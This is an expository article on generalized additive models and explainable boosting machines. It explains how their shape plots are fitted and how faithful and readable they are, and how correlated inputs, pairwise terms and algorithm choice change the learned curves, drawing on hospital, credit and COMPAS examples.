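# Faithfulness and readability in additive shape-function models

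## Additive models and the curves they learn

A generalized additive model (GAM) predicts an outcome by adding up separate contributions, one from each input, where an input is a column of the data such as a patient's age or a borrower's income. The model learns a curve for each input, called its shape function, which turns the input's value into a contribution. Each curve depends on a single input, so it fits on an ordinary graph, and the graphs together with one constant make up the complete model. The statisticians Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani described this class of models in 1986. *GAM(e) Changer or Not?* (Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues, 2022) lists finance, health care, energy supply and geology among the fields that have used them since.

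Almost anyone can read a graph of risk against age, and its curve can match the model's arithmetic exactly. A doctor or loan officer can still look at the curve and miss a pattern that would harm patients or borrowers. Finding out how often this happens first requires understanding how the curves are produced, because the choice of scale and the fitting algorithm both affect what the graph shows.

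### The formula and the log-odds scale

The general form of the model is

$$g(E[y]) = b + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_p(x_p)$$

where $y$ is the outcome, $E[y]$ is its expected value for a given person, $x_j$ is the value of input number $j$, $f_j$ is the shape function for that input, and $b$ is a constant. The remaining symbol, $g$, is the link function. It sets the scale on which the contributions add. For a house price, $g$ can leave the expected value as it is, and every contribution is then an amount of money. For a yes-or-no outcome such as death, the expected value is a probability $p$, and adding contributions to a probability directly would soon produce values below 0 or above 1. Models of risk therefore add on the log-odds scale:

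$$g(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The odds $p/(1-p)$ range from zero to infinity and their logarithm ranges from minus to plus infinity, so any sum of contributions corresponds to a valid probability. The probability for a total $s$ is $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. A total of 0 means a risk of 50%, −1 means 27%, −2 means 12% and −3 about 5%. Adding 1 to the total always multiplies the odds by about 2.7, but the change in percentage points is large near 50% and small when the risk is close to zero.

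Logistic regression, the standard risk model in medicine and credit, is the additive model in which every shape function is a straight line, $f_j(x_j) = w_j x_j$. One extra year of age therefore adds the same amount to the log-odds at 30 as at 80. Analysts who doubt this have to add the nonlinearity by hand. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes medical experts who split age into ten ranges, from 18–39 up to 89 and over, so that a logistic regression could give each range its own weight. A GAM learns the shape of each function from the data and still adds their outputs together.

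Summing the curves still restricts what the model can represent. In a model with only single-input curves, ten more years of age shift the log-odds by the same amount for a patient with cancer as for a patient without it. If the effect of age differs between these patients, no choice of curves can capture this.

### Fitting an explainable boosting machine

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM whose curves are sums of many very small decision trees. The usual implementation is in the open-source package InterpretML. Its documentation lists the default settings, which vary somewhat between releases.

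The program first sorts the values of each numeric input into bins that hold roughly equal numbers of rows. InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* sets a maximum of 1,024 bins per input and puts missing values in a separate bin. Binning removes the differences between values in the same bin, so the finished curve is made of steps, even where it looks smooth.

All curves begin flat at zero. For each row in the training data, the program computes the residual, the gap between the actual outcome and the current prediction. It then takes one input, say age, and fits a tree to the residuals using only that input. With default settings the tree has two leaves, so it makes a single cut, for instance between patients under 67 and the rest, and assigns one value to each side. The program multiplies those two values by a small factor, the learning rate (0.04 in the regression defaults), and adds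 them to the age curve. Then it recomputes the residuals and does the same for the next input. After the last input it returns to the first, and it repeats this cycle, possibly thousands of times, until the predictions stop improving on a held-out share of the data.

Ordinary boosting lets each new tree use whichever input reduces the error most, so when two inputs are correlated, the stronger one can get nearly all the credit. InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine* explains that cycling through the inputs one at a time, in very small steps, makes their order irrelevant and lets each correlated input account for some of the remaining error. Since February 2024, the program has by default mixed this cycling with greedy steps, which use the most useful input at that moment. It also now starts with a few hundred heavily smoothed rounds. The documentation warns that the resulting graphs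 can differ from those of earlier versions. An EBM curve in a paper from 2015 or 2021 therefore comes from a somewhat different procedure than one fitted today with the same package.

Fitting the model to a slightly different sample of patients would produce different curves, so the program repeats the whole fit on different random subsets of the data and averages the results. By default, the package repeats the fit 14 or 16 times, depending on the release. Caruana and colleagues used 100 repetitions for one of their hospital models.

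The next step is to centre the curves. Raising the whole age curve by 1 and lowering the whole blood urea curve by 1 would change both graphs but leave every prediction the same. To fix each curve's height, the program subtracts the curve's average over the training data and adds that average to the constant $b$. Caruana and colleagues then choose the constant so that the average predicted probability equals the observed rate. After centring, a point above zero raises the risk relative to the training population and a point below zero lowers it. Because zero depends on the training population, the same age effect fitted at a hospital with older patients would produce the same curve, shifted down. Centring also lets an analyst delete a graph without pushing the model's predictions up or down overall.

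Last come the pairwise terms, which relax the restriction to single inputs:

$$g(E[y]) = b + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Each $f_{ij}$ is a surface over two inputs, usually drawn as a heat map in which colour shows the size of the contribution. Caruana (2020) describes the fitting procedure in a tutorial. The program first fits the single-input curves and freezes them. It then computes what they leave unexplained, ranks all possible pairs by how well each would account for that remainder, and boosts a chosen number of pairs in the same round-robin fashion. The ranking is necessary because the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of inputs. A hospital model with 46 inputs had 1,035 possible pairs and kept ten. When an input appears in a pairwise term, its single curve no longer shows its full contribution, so readers have to look at the heat map as well.

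### Splines and neural additive models

Trees are a fairly recent way to build the curves. Hastie and Tibshirani used splines, which are short polynomial pieces joined end to end, usually with a penalty on wiggling, adjusted by the analyst or an automatic criterion. Splines give smooth curves, and Zschech and colleagues cite work that found them often too smooth for real data, where risk may jump at a threshold. Kishimoto, Yamanishi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* that a neural additive model gives each input its own small neural network, which takes in one number and outputs another, and trains all the networks together. In their experiments, the version with a network for every pair of inputs ran out of memory beyond about a hundred inputs. All three kinds of model use the same formula and produce the same kind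 of graph, but Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021) showed in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* that they can produce conflicting curves from the same data at similar accuracy.

### What a shape plot shows

A shape plot shows an input's values on the horizontal axis and their contribution to the prediction, in log-odds for a risk model, on the vertical axis. For a yes-or-no input such as a history of asthma, the curve has only two levels. The program predicts by looking up each input's value in a table and adding the results, and the curve is a plot of that same table. Software that stretches every graph to fill its frame will make a trivial input look important, so Caruana and colleagues drew all their single-input graphs on one vertical scale.

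The error band around the curve shows how much the curve moved between the repeated fits, and commonly extends one standard deviation either way. Caruana and colleagues rightly called their version "pseudo-errorbars". Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, describe the usual bands as only heuristically justified, meaning that nobody has shown that they contain the true curve with any stated frequency. They propose a modified algorithm that keeps a running average of trees instead of the ordinary EBM's sum. The averaged fit settles towards a form whose statistical behaviour is known, which lets them derive confidence intervals for each curve. Their proof assumes that the outcome is a sum of single-input effects plus noise. Even these better intervals show only how far the curve would move if someone collected a new dataset of the same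 kind and refitted the model. If hospitals recorded or treated one group of patients differently from the rest, the new dataset would contain the same distortion, and the band could be very tight around a misleading curve.

A plot of a shape function should include a histogram of the training data below the curve, because the curve deserves little trust where there are few data points. In the pneumonia data of Caruana and colleagues, most patients were between 60 and 90, and the risk curve appeared to fall after the age of 100. Very few patients were older than 95, and the error bars there were wide enough to allow a flat line, so the researchers attributed the drop to mild overfitting. Without the histogram and error bars, a reader might have looked for a medical explanation.

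### One patient, worked through

Anyone with the graphs can reproduce a prediction by hand. In this example, which uses invented numbers, an elderly patient has pneumonia, raised blood urea (a waste product that builds up when the kidneys work poorly) and a history of asthma. All other inputs contribute zero.

| Term | Contribution (log-odds) | Running total | Risk at that total |
|---|---|---|---|
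| Baseline | −2.20 | −2.20 | 10% |
| Age | +0.35 | −1.85 | 14% |
| Blood urea | +0.40 | −1.45 | 19% |
| Asthma | −0.30 | −1.75 | 15% |

The final risk is $1/(1+e^{1.75})$, or about 15%. Reordering the rows changes the intermediate percentages but not the final risk or the contributions. Here the asthma term lowers the risk from 19% to 15%. For a patient whose other terms added up to −4, the same −0.30 would lower it from 1.8% to 1.3%. The graphs therefore use log-odds, where a contribution has a fixed size, and a reader who thinks in percentages can misjudge how much a term matters for a particular patient.

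A reader can inspect every step in the table and still miss a warning. The minus sign on asthma imitates a real model, which had learned that asthmatics with pneumonia died less often. They did so because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. Someone using the prediction to decide who can go home would want to know that, but the table doesn't show it.

### How accurate these models are

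For years, people argued for GAMs partly by claiming that readable models lose little or no accuracy. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven GAMs with seven common machine learning models on twenty tabular datasets, with 68,500 training runs, and concluded that there was no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. *A Comparative Analysis of Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets and found that EBMs were consistently good at predicting quantities. The methods differed less on yes-or-no outcomes, which include most medical and credit decisions.

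The comparison between additive models and the best unreadable models has changed. TabArena, a running benchmark of 51 datasets, ranks methods by Elo, the rating system from chess. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a technical report on one of the competing models, a lead of 400 points means an expected ten wins for every loss, and a random forest (an average of many large decision trees) with default settings scores 1,000. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) published the full table of 99 entries at the end of October 2026. The figures below use the tuned and ensembled version of each method, except for Kumo-Tabular, which ran on default settings. The last column gives the percentage by which the best method on each dataset had lower error than the method in that row, averaged across datasets.

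| Method | Elo | Average shortfall from the best |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (pretrained network, top of the table) | 1,957 | 4% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees without the additive restriction) | 1,410 | 17% |
| EBM | 1,254 | 21% |
| Linear model | 988 | 34% |

By these ratings, an EBM should beat a linear model on about four in five datasets and LightGBM on fewer than one in three. The gap to LightGBM comes almost entirely from tuning, since the two are rated nearly equal with default settings, at 1,191 and 1,184. An EBM should beat Kumo-Tabular on only about one dataset in fifty. Kumo-Tabular belongs to a newer class of networks that are pretrained on many tables and then predict for a new one without further training.

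These are averages, and the difference may be negligible on a particular hospital's data. But in general, readable curves no longer come without some loss of accuracy. An organisation that chooses an EBM in late 2026 will usually accept that loss to get the graphs, and this is worthwhile only if somebody looks at them and catches problems that would otherwise have done harm.

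## What it means for a shape plot to be faithful

Developers of additive models advertise their graphs as exact. InterpretML's project page offers "exact explanations", and *Neural Additive Models* (2020) calls its graphs "an exact description" of how the model computes a prediction. The claim is largely correct, but it concerns only whether the graph matches the model. An exact graph can still misrepresent the patients in the data, lead a doctor towards the wrong treatment, or go unread among several thousand others.

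### Four properties of a plot

A plot is *faithful to the model* if it correctly shows how the model computes its output. It is *faithful to the data* if the curve matches the pattern in the data rather than reflecting a bias of the fitting algorithm, such as a tendency to smooth over sudden jumps. It is *right for the decision* if the pattern still holds once people act on the prediction. It is *readable* if its users can understand it and draw correct conclusions from it.

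A plot can have one of these properties and lack another. In the table below, the chart of raw death rates is invented, and the other examples come from the hospital models of Caruana and colleagues.

| Plot | Faithful to the model | Faithful to the data | Right for the decision | Readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia | yes | yes | no | yes |
| The same graph after an analyst redraws it so that asthma raises the risk | yes | no | closer | yes |
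| Risk falls after the age of 100 | yes | probably not | probably not | yes |
| Death rates by age, counted from records but labelled as the model's age curve | no | yes | unknown | yes |
| All 4,456 terms of a model of hospital readmission | yes | unknown | unknown | no |

The asthma graph matches the records, so more data or a better algorithm would have produced the same graph. After an analyst redraws it, the model predicts from the new version, so the graph and model still agree with each other but no longer match the records.

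A shape function describes what an input adds when the model already has the others, so the pattern it shows can differ from the input's own relationship with the target in the data. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives a small example. One input mixes the quantity of interest with unrelated interference, $x_1 = s + d$, and another measures the interference alone, $x_2 = d$. A model can recover $s$ perfectly as $x_1 - x_2$. Its two plots are straight lines of equal steepness, one rising and one falling, yet $x_2$ by itself has no relationship with $s$. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor.

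*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) describes a medical version, in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so the model has to correct for age. If blood pressure tends to rise with age, the age curve will slope downwards, and a reader could wrongly conclude that older people get the disease less often. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) argues that such cases refute the idea that linear models are easy to interpret. That goes too far, because the curve correctly shows what age adds among patients with the same blood pressure, though a reader has to know to interpret it that way.

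A similar choice arises with Shapley values, a popular way of dividing one prediction among its inputs. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when that input is revealed, taken over all the orders in which the inputs could be revealed. A program that computes these values has to fill in the inputs that are still hidden. If it ignores correlations, only inputs that the model uses receive credit. An unused input can also receive credit if the program takes correlations into account, because the input may be correlated with one the model uses. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) names these two options in its title and argues that the choice should depend on the application. For a GAM without pairwise terms, the Shapley values that ignore correlations are the heights of the centred curves.

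### Faithful and plausible explanations

Much of the literature on faithfulness concerns explanations added to a finished model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. In the paper's example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. An explanation that is convincing but wrong about the model may be the worst case, because the judge will rely on it.

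An explanation can help its users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions by trusting the better-looking highlights, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. For shape plots, it matters more that an explanation can be faithful and still look implausible. A doctor who finds an exact curve implausible may well have found a fault in the model, which is the reason for inspecting the plot, but not a fault in the explanation.

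*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that explanations added after a model is built cannot be completely faithful to it. An explanation that matched the model everywhere would be equal to it, making the original unnecessary. A simpler explanation must therefore differ from the model somewhere. If it is wrong in one case out of ten, a user cannot tell whether it is wrong in the present case.

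It would not be enough either for a stand-in model to match the predictions, because it can reach them from different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found an effect of race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, and Rudin considers it entirely possible that COMPAS uses only inputs like these. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin recommends models that people can read directly, and lists additivity among the restrictions that can make a model readable.

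Jacovi and Goldberg warn that inherent interpretability is a claim somebody has to verify. Their example is attention weights, the numbers that set how strongly each word influences a language model's next step. Some researchers regarded these weights as a built-in explanation until others cast doubt on that view. An additive model is much easier to verify, since anyone can add up the values read from its graphs and compare the total with the model's output.

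### Three conditions for an exact match

An additive model needs no stand-in, because its plots display the same values that the program adds up. They therefore match the model by construction, under three conditions:

1. Every input has a fixed meaning that the reader knows.
2. The plotted terms sum exactly to the output.
3. The reader can see and understand every term.

A small model can meet all three. *SeqMaestro* (2026), a tool for studying genetic sequences, fits EBMs with ten inputs and no pairwise terms, so ten curves show the whole model. This is harder with hospital data, first because the meaning of the inputs can be unclear. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) counts a model as one that people can explain part by part only if its inputs are readily interpretable.

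In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of 0, which meant that staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The plot still has a curve across that range, and it correctly shows what the model would add for a rate of 80. A reader who trusts the axis label will take this as the risk at a normal heart rate, but the patients with normal heart rates are all at 0. Giving missing values their own bin helps, but InterpretML warns that the bin's position can itself change the graphs. Curves inside a neural network pose a harder problem, since most of their inputs are the outputs of other curves and have no labels.

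The terms of a risk model sum exactly in log-odds, but no set of single-input curves in percentages would sum to the predicted risk. A contribution of +1 takes one patient from 10% to about 23% and another from 50% to 73%. If two illnesses each add 1 for a patient who starts at 10%, either illness alone raises the risk by 13 percentage points, but adding the second raises it by another 22 points, to 45%. The illnesses reinforce each other's effect on the risk, even though the model contains no pairwise term.

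Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, discuss the same phenomenon using multiplication as an example. The product of two inputs requires a pairwise term, but the logarithm of the product is a sum of two single-input curves. Whether two inputs interact therefore depends on the scale of the output, so a missing heat map is not evidence that two illnesses affect the risk of death independently.

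### What pairwise terms do to a single curve

When a model has pairwise terms, part of an input's effect can be shown either in its own curve or in a heat map. Moving it from one to the other changes the graphs but none of the predictions. For example, suppose a model has two yes-or-no inputs, kidney disease and cancer, and outputs 1 for patients with both and 0 for everyone else. All four combinations are equally common. Each version below produces exactly this output. In every version, the constant is 0.25, each term averages zero, and the kidney disease graph is identical to the cancer graph.

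| Version | Cancer graph: no / yes | Heat map: neither / one / both |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0 / 0 | −0.25 / −0.25 / +0.75 |
| Falling | +0.50 / −0.50 | −1.25 / −0.25 / +1.75 |
| Rising | −0.25 / +0.25 | +0.25 / −0.25 / +0.25 |

A reader who saw only the cancer graph of the falling version would conclude that cancer protects patients.

Lengerich and colleagues remove the ambiguity with the rule that a heat map may contain only what the single curves cannot express. For each row of the heat map, their program computes the average, weighted by how common each cell is, subtracts it from the row, and adds it to the matching point of the single curve. It then does the same for each column, and repeats both steps until every average is zero. They call the result purified. The procedure produces the rising version whether it starts from the flat or the falling one.

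The difference can be large in real models. In a boosted-tree model of California house prices, the original heat map of latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean, and purification removed this error. EBMs are less vulnerable because the program fits the single curves before the pairs. In an EBM for deaths in intensive care, purification left the age curve almost unchanged but noticeably altered the curve for blood urea, which appeared in many pairs.

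Purification uses averages that depend on how common each combination of values is, so no single curve it produces is correct for all purposes. Lengerich and colleagues got different blood urea curves from the same model when they used different estimates of how common the combinations were. In a model with pairwise terms, a single curve therefore describes the model together with a particular population.

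It is debatable whether the unpurified graphs are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg identify an assumption behind much of the literature, that two models reason in the same way if and only if they make the same predictions. On this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it explains two such models differently, and unpurified graphs fail that test. Yet each version in the table correctly displays the numbers that its own program adds up, so developers can promise that the graphs show the arithmetic exactly.

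### More terms than anyone can read

At one minute per graph, reading all 4,456 terms of the readmission model would take more than 74 hours. Modern software makes it easy to build models of this size. According to InterpretML, EBMs that predict quantities tend to perform well with 25 to 50 times as many pairwise terms as inputs, which is usually too many to interpret. With 100 inputs, that means at least 2,500 heat maps. The package also accepts terms over three or more inputs. InterpretML's *Custom Interactions* shows that it leaves these out of the graphs of the whole model but still reports their exact contribution to each prediction.

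*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) argues that no type of model, including linear models and decision trees, is readable at every size. In its strictest sense, transparency requires that a person can step through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. Rudin cites psychological research indicating that people can handle only about seven items at once. Most useful GAMs would fail such a test. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) credits them with a weaker property, decomposability, which means that a reader can examine each part independently of the rest. This is often enough to find a faulty curve if someone looks at its graph.

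*BAM* (2026) notes that curves free to take any shape can be hard to interpret even one at a time, and proposes a model that restricts each curve to a compact formula. This makes the graphs simpler, but a formula that cannot represent a real jump in risk would hide it, so a more readable graph can be less faithful to the data.

### Which explanations are hard to compute

Instead of looking at curves, a loan applicant may ask which facts settled the decision or what would have changed it. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) examines whether a program can answer such questions efficiently for models with only single-input terms. In this analysis, a model outputs yes when the total reaches a cut-off and no otherwise.

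Suppose an applicant's total is 1.0 above the cut-off for approval. A different income could lower it by at most 0.9, a different debt by 0.6, a different length of employment by 0.3 and a different age by 0.2. If income and debt stay as they are, the other two can lower the total by at most 0.5, so income and debt together guarantee approval, though no single input does. To work this out, a program only needs to find the lowest point of each curve and sort the possible reductions.

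Whether the lowest point can be found quickly depends on the type of curve and the values the input can take. In the table below, "easy" means that some method's running time grows only polynomially with the model's size. "Hard" means that no such method works for all models unless P = NP, which is widely believed to be false, though particular models may still be easy. The results on Shapley values assume that the inputs are independent.

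| Question | Short list of possible values, any type of curve | Wide-ranging or continuous values, splines | Wide-ranging or continuous values, boosted trees or neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which smallest set of inputs guarantees the decision? | easy | easy | hard |
| Which smallest set of inputs could reverse it? | easy | easy | hard |
| What are the Shapley values of the total? | easy | easy | hard |
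| What are the Shapley values of the yes-or-no decision? | hard, but easy after rounding | hard | hard |
| Can a given input ever change a decision? | hard | easy if continuous, otherwise hard | hard |

The program can try every value in a short list, and it can use a formula to calculate the lowest point of each piece of a cubic spline. A deep neural network has no such shortcut, because even with a single input, the number of bends in its curve can grow exponentially with its depth.

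The hardness result for boosted trees is doubtful. A tree that uses one input can change its output only at its cuts, so a sum of such trees has at most one more flat stretch than it has cuts, and a program can check every stretch. This doubt matters little in practice for EBMs, because they bin their inputs and so the results for short lists apply to the finished model. Bassan and colleagues recommend binning as a remedy for other additive models too.

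The yes-or-no decision is harder to explain than the total because the cut-off makes it non-additive. The effect of one input on the decision depends on how close the others have brought the total to the cut-off. Forty yes-or-no inputs have about a trillion combinations, too many to check one by one. If the program rounds every contribution to a multiple of 0.01 and all totals lie between −5 and 5, only 1,001 totals are possible. The program can then add the inputs one at a time, counting how many combinations give each total.

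Additivity makes some explanations easier to compute. When inputs can take only a few values, the smallest sets and the Shapley values of the total are hard to compute for ordinary neural networks and tree ensembles but easy for their additive versions. For wide-ranging or continuous inputs, Bassan and colleagues found an advantage only for the smallest set that guarantees a decision, which was still hard to compute.

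So an additive form does not make every explanation easy to compute, even though the plots stay exact. A lender with a binned EBM can quickly work out which facts guaranteed an approval, but may have no quick way to prove that an input such as postcode never changes a decision, unless the postcode curve is completely flat. The analysis also leaves out pairwise terms, which many EBMs contain.

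## Whether the data determine the curve

Two additive models can make the same prediction for every patient and still have graphs that contradict each other. Each set of graphs matches its own model exactly, and the data give no reason to prefer one set over the other. This can happen whenever inputs contain overlapping information, as they usually do in hospital and credit records.

### Three models with the same predictions

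Suppose a hospital takes all its training records from a single year and stores both age and year of birth. Let $x$ be a patient's age and $z$ the birth year, each measured in decades from its average. Someone a decade older than average was born a decade earlier than average, so $z = -x$. Suppose each decade of age adds 1 to the log-odds of death. The three sums below all reproduce this effect, and the table shows their terms for a patient one decade older than average.

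| Model | Contribution of age | Contribution of birth year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| $-z$ | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| $3x + 2z$ | +3 | −2 | +1 |

In the model $3x + 2z$, the graph for birth year slopes upwards, so being born later appears to raise the risk of death, although people born later in the records are younger and die less often. The age curve offsets this slope because it is three times as steep as in the model $x$. Since $z = -x$ for these patients, $(1+k)x + kz$ equals $x$ for any number $k$, so infinitely many models give the same predictions. Centring the curves does not determine which model to use, and neither does adding records from the same year, because $z = -x$ holds for those patients too.

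The models make different predictions once the relationship between age and birth year changes. Ten years later, a patient of average age has a birth year one decade after the training average, so $x = 0$ and $z = 1$. The model $x$ still predicts average risk, while $-z$ lowers the log-odds by 1 and $3x + 2z$ raises them by 2. The hospital could not have detected these differences by testing the models on the original records.

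Kolmogorov-Arnold networks and sparse autoencoders, two proposed ways of making neural networks easier to inspect, leave similar choices open.

### Near-duplicates and concurvity

Near-duplicate inputs are more common than exact duplicates. If $z = -x + e$, where $e$ is a small discrepancy, then $(1+k)x + kz$ equals $x + ke$. With a typical discrepancy of 0.1, the predictions of $3x + 2z$ differ from those of $x$ by only about 0.2. Unlike with exact duplicates, the data can favour one model, but only through the patients for whom $z$ differs from $-x$. A little noise in the outcomes can outweigh that evidence and change the fitted curves substantially.

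Overlap can also involve several inputs and curved relationships. Statisticians speak of concurvity when some curve of one input can be nearly reproduced by a sum of curves of other inputs. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, write this as

$$h_i(x_i) \approx \sum_{j \neq i} h_j(x_j)$$

A program can then add any multiple of $h_i$ to the curve for input $i$, subtract the same multiple of each $h_j$ from the other curves, and leave the predictions almost unchanged.

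A table of correlations between the inputs may not show that one input depends on another. In *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023) drew one input from a bell curve centred on zero and used its absolute value as a second input. The two have zero correlation, although the first completely determines the second. The outcome was equal to the second input, so a neural additive model could have ignored the first. The model used both, and their contributions to the prediction had a correlation of 0.92.

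Zhang and colleagues show that accuracy may help little in choosing between explanations. In their artificial dataset of seven inputs, the outcome depends directly on inputs 1, 5 and 6, but input 5 is roughly the square of input 3. A neural additive model given the correct three inputs had a typical error of 0.528 on new data. With input 3 in place of input 5, the error was 0.539, and each figure varied by about 0.01 between training runs. An analyst who had only these errors could easily publish a curve for input 3, which has no direct effect, and leave out input 5, which does.

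### How the algorithm divides the credit

When several sets of curves fit the data equally well, the fitting algorithm determines which set is returned. An EBM tends to split a shared signal evenly. In *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models*, Bosschieter, França and colleagues (2025) fitted an EBM to a million rows in which one input was a copy of the other, and each curve carried half the signal. For $z = -x$, splitting the signal $x$ evenly gives $\tfrac{1}{2}x - \tfrac{1}{2}z$.

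In a linear model, a penalty on squared slopes gives the same answer. The squares add up to 0.5 for the even split, 1 for $x$ alone and 13 for $3x + 2z$. A penalty on absolute slopes also rules out $3x + 2z$, which totals 5, but it cannot distinguish between $x$, $-z$ and the mixtures of the two, which all total 1.

Greedy boosting instead concentrates the credit on one of the near-duplicate inputs, and the choice between them can be almost arbitrary. According to *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), tiny numerical differences determine which one a tree uses first, and changing the random seed can reverse their order of importance with hardly any effect on accuracy.

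Cycling through the inputs avoids much of this arbitrariness, but splitting an effect evenly between similar inputs is also a convention. If only one of two near-identical inputs affects the outcome, an EBM may still attribute about half of the effect to each.

The error bands may be narrow even when the data don't determine the curve, because the curves agree if every repeated fit splits the signal evenly. The guarantee for the confidence intervals that Fang and colleagues derived for a modified EBM doesn't apply to exact duplicates. Their proof assumes that the data spread over a region with a density that is neither zero nor infinite, but when $z = -x$ all the points lie on a line.

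### Equally accurate models that disagree

Chang and colleagues tested how much the choice of algorithm matters on real data. They fitted nine kinds of GAM to ten datasets, six of them medical, with between 457 and 284,807 rows. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random person who had the outcome above a random person who did not. Four kinds were almost equal on average:

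- EBMs, at 86.6%
- one-cut trees fitted with the boosting package XGBoost, also at 86.6%
- splines, at 86.5%
- the fused lasso additive model (FLAM), at 86.4%. It penalises differences between neighbouring points on a curve, which produces flat stretches with occasional steps.

The models' graphs differed far more than their accuracy. In one dataset, the task was to predict which of 6,172 defendants from Broward County, Florida, would reoffend. ProPublica had investigated the county's COMPAS scores. Chang and colleagues included a sparse EBM, which boosts features greedily instead of cycling through them. Its graph showed no effect of race, while the spline and FLAM graphs showed clear differences between racial groups. The AUCs of the sparse EBM, spline and FLAM were 74.5%, 74.3% and 74.2% respectively. For length of stay in jail, FLAM's graph was flat, while the spline's rose steeply. Chang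 and colleagues describe the spline as overconfident where it had little data.

Predictions can depend on race even when the race curve is flat, because correlated inputs can carry the effect. Deleting a race curve after training can therefore leave part of that effect in the predictions. The ordinary EBM, which spreads credit over more inputs, showed larger effects of race and sex than the sparse one. Chang and colleagues do not claim to know which version is causally correct, but they prefer the ordinary EBM for detecting bias because it gives readers something to investigate. That is a good reason even if the size of the effect is uncertain.

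They also compared how well the two EBMs predicted for different groups. The table shows the average loss, which is lower for better predictions and penalises confident mistakes heavily. The Adult dataset comes from the 1994 US census, and the models use it to predict whether someone earns over $50,000 a year.

| Dataset and group | People | Ordinary EBM | Sparse EBM | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
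| COMPAS, everyone | 6,172 | 0.586 | 0.589 | +0.5% |
| COMPAS, Black | 3,175 | 0.591 | 0.595 | +0.7% |
| COMPAS, white | 2,103 | 0.590 | 0.590 | 0.0% |
| COMPAS, Asian | 31 | 0.470 | 0.500 | +6.5% |
| COMPAS, Native American | 11 | 0.571 | 0.558 | −2.3% |
| Adult, everyone | 32,561 | 0.265 | 0.279 | +5.3% |
| Adult, white | 27,816 | 0.277 | 0.291 | +5.2% |
| Adult, Native American | 311 | 0.204 | 0.219 | +7.1% |
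| Adult, other | 271 | 0.137 | 0.164 | +19.1% |

Chang and colleagues conclude that sparse GAMs can be unfair to small groups. The COMPAS figures are weak evidence for this, since the two smallest groups have only 31 and 11 people and their results go in opposite directions. The Adult figures are better evidence, although the sparse model was worse there for everyone. Removing race from the ordinary EBM on the Adult data gives a cleaner comparison. The overall loss rose by only 0.15%, but the loss for Native Americans rose by 5.6%.

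### Jumps that smooth curves hide and jagged curves invent

Chang and colleagues also fitted GAMs to the records of 24,508 intensive-care patients and looked for signs of how staff had treated the patients and recorded their data. One input, the PF ratio, measures how well a patient's lungs pass oxygen into the blood. The EBM and FLAM curves showed a sharp drop in the risk of death at a ratio of 332. Staff usually didn't measure the ratio in healthier patients, and the missing values had been replaced with the average, 332. The drop therefore marked a group of healthier patients with no measurement. The spline could not bend sharply enough to show the drop, so it became distorted between 300 and 600 and underestimated the risk of patients in that range.

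For systolic blood pressure, the EBM curve rose but dipped near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues think treatment probably caused the dips. Doctors use these round numbers as thresholds, so patients just above one receive more aggressive care and die less often than patients just below it. The XGBoost model also found the dips, while the spline and FLAM curves were too smooth or flat to show them.

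Another experiment in the same paper makes the apparent case for trees less clear. Chang and colleagues kept the real inputs but replaced the outcomes with ones generated by a GAM they had already fitted, so they knew the true curves. They did this with five kinds of GAM, and each algorithm did best on data from its own kind. When a spline generated the outcomes, the true blood pressure curve was smooth, but the EBM and XGBoost curves still had an abrupt jump at 225 and a drop at 175.

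Those are two of the three places where the trees had found dips in the real data. Treatment may still explain the real dips, but a dip in a tree-based curve is not enough to show that it does. Evidence from the records, such as a sudden increase in treatment just above 175, would be stronger.

To compare the algorithms, Chang and colleagues measured the average gap between the learned and true curves. They rescaled this gap so that the best algorithm on each dataset scored 100 and the worst scored 0. They then took each algorithm's lowest score across the five generators and averaged those scores over six datasets.

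| Algorithm | Average worst-case score |
|---|---|
| FLAM | 53.8 |
| XGBoost with one-cut trees | 52.2 |
| EBM | 38.1 |
| Spline | 35.1 |
| Sparse EBM | 22.8 |
| Logistic regression | 20.3 |

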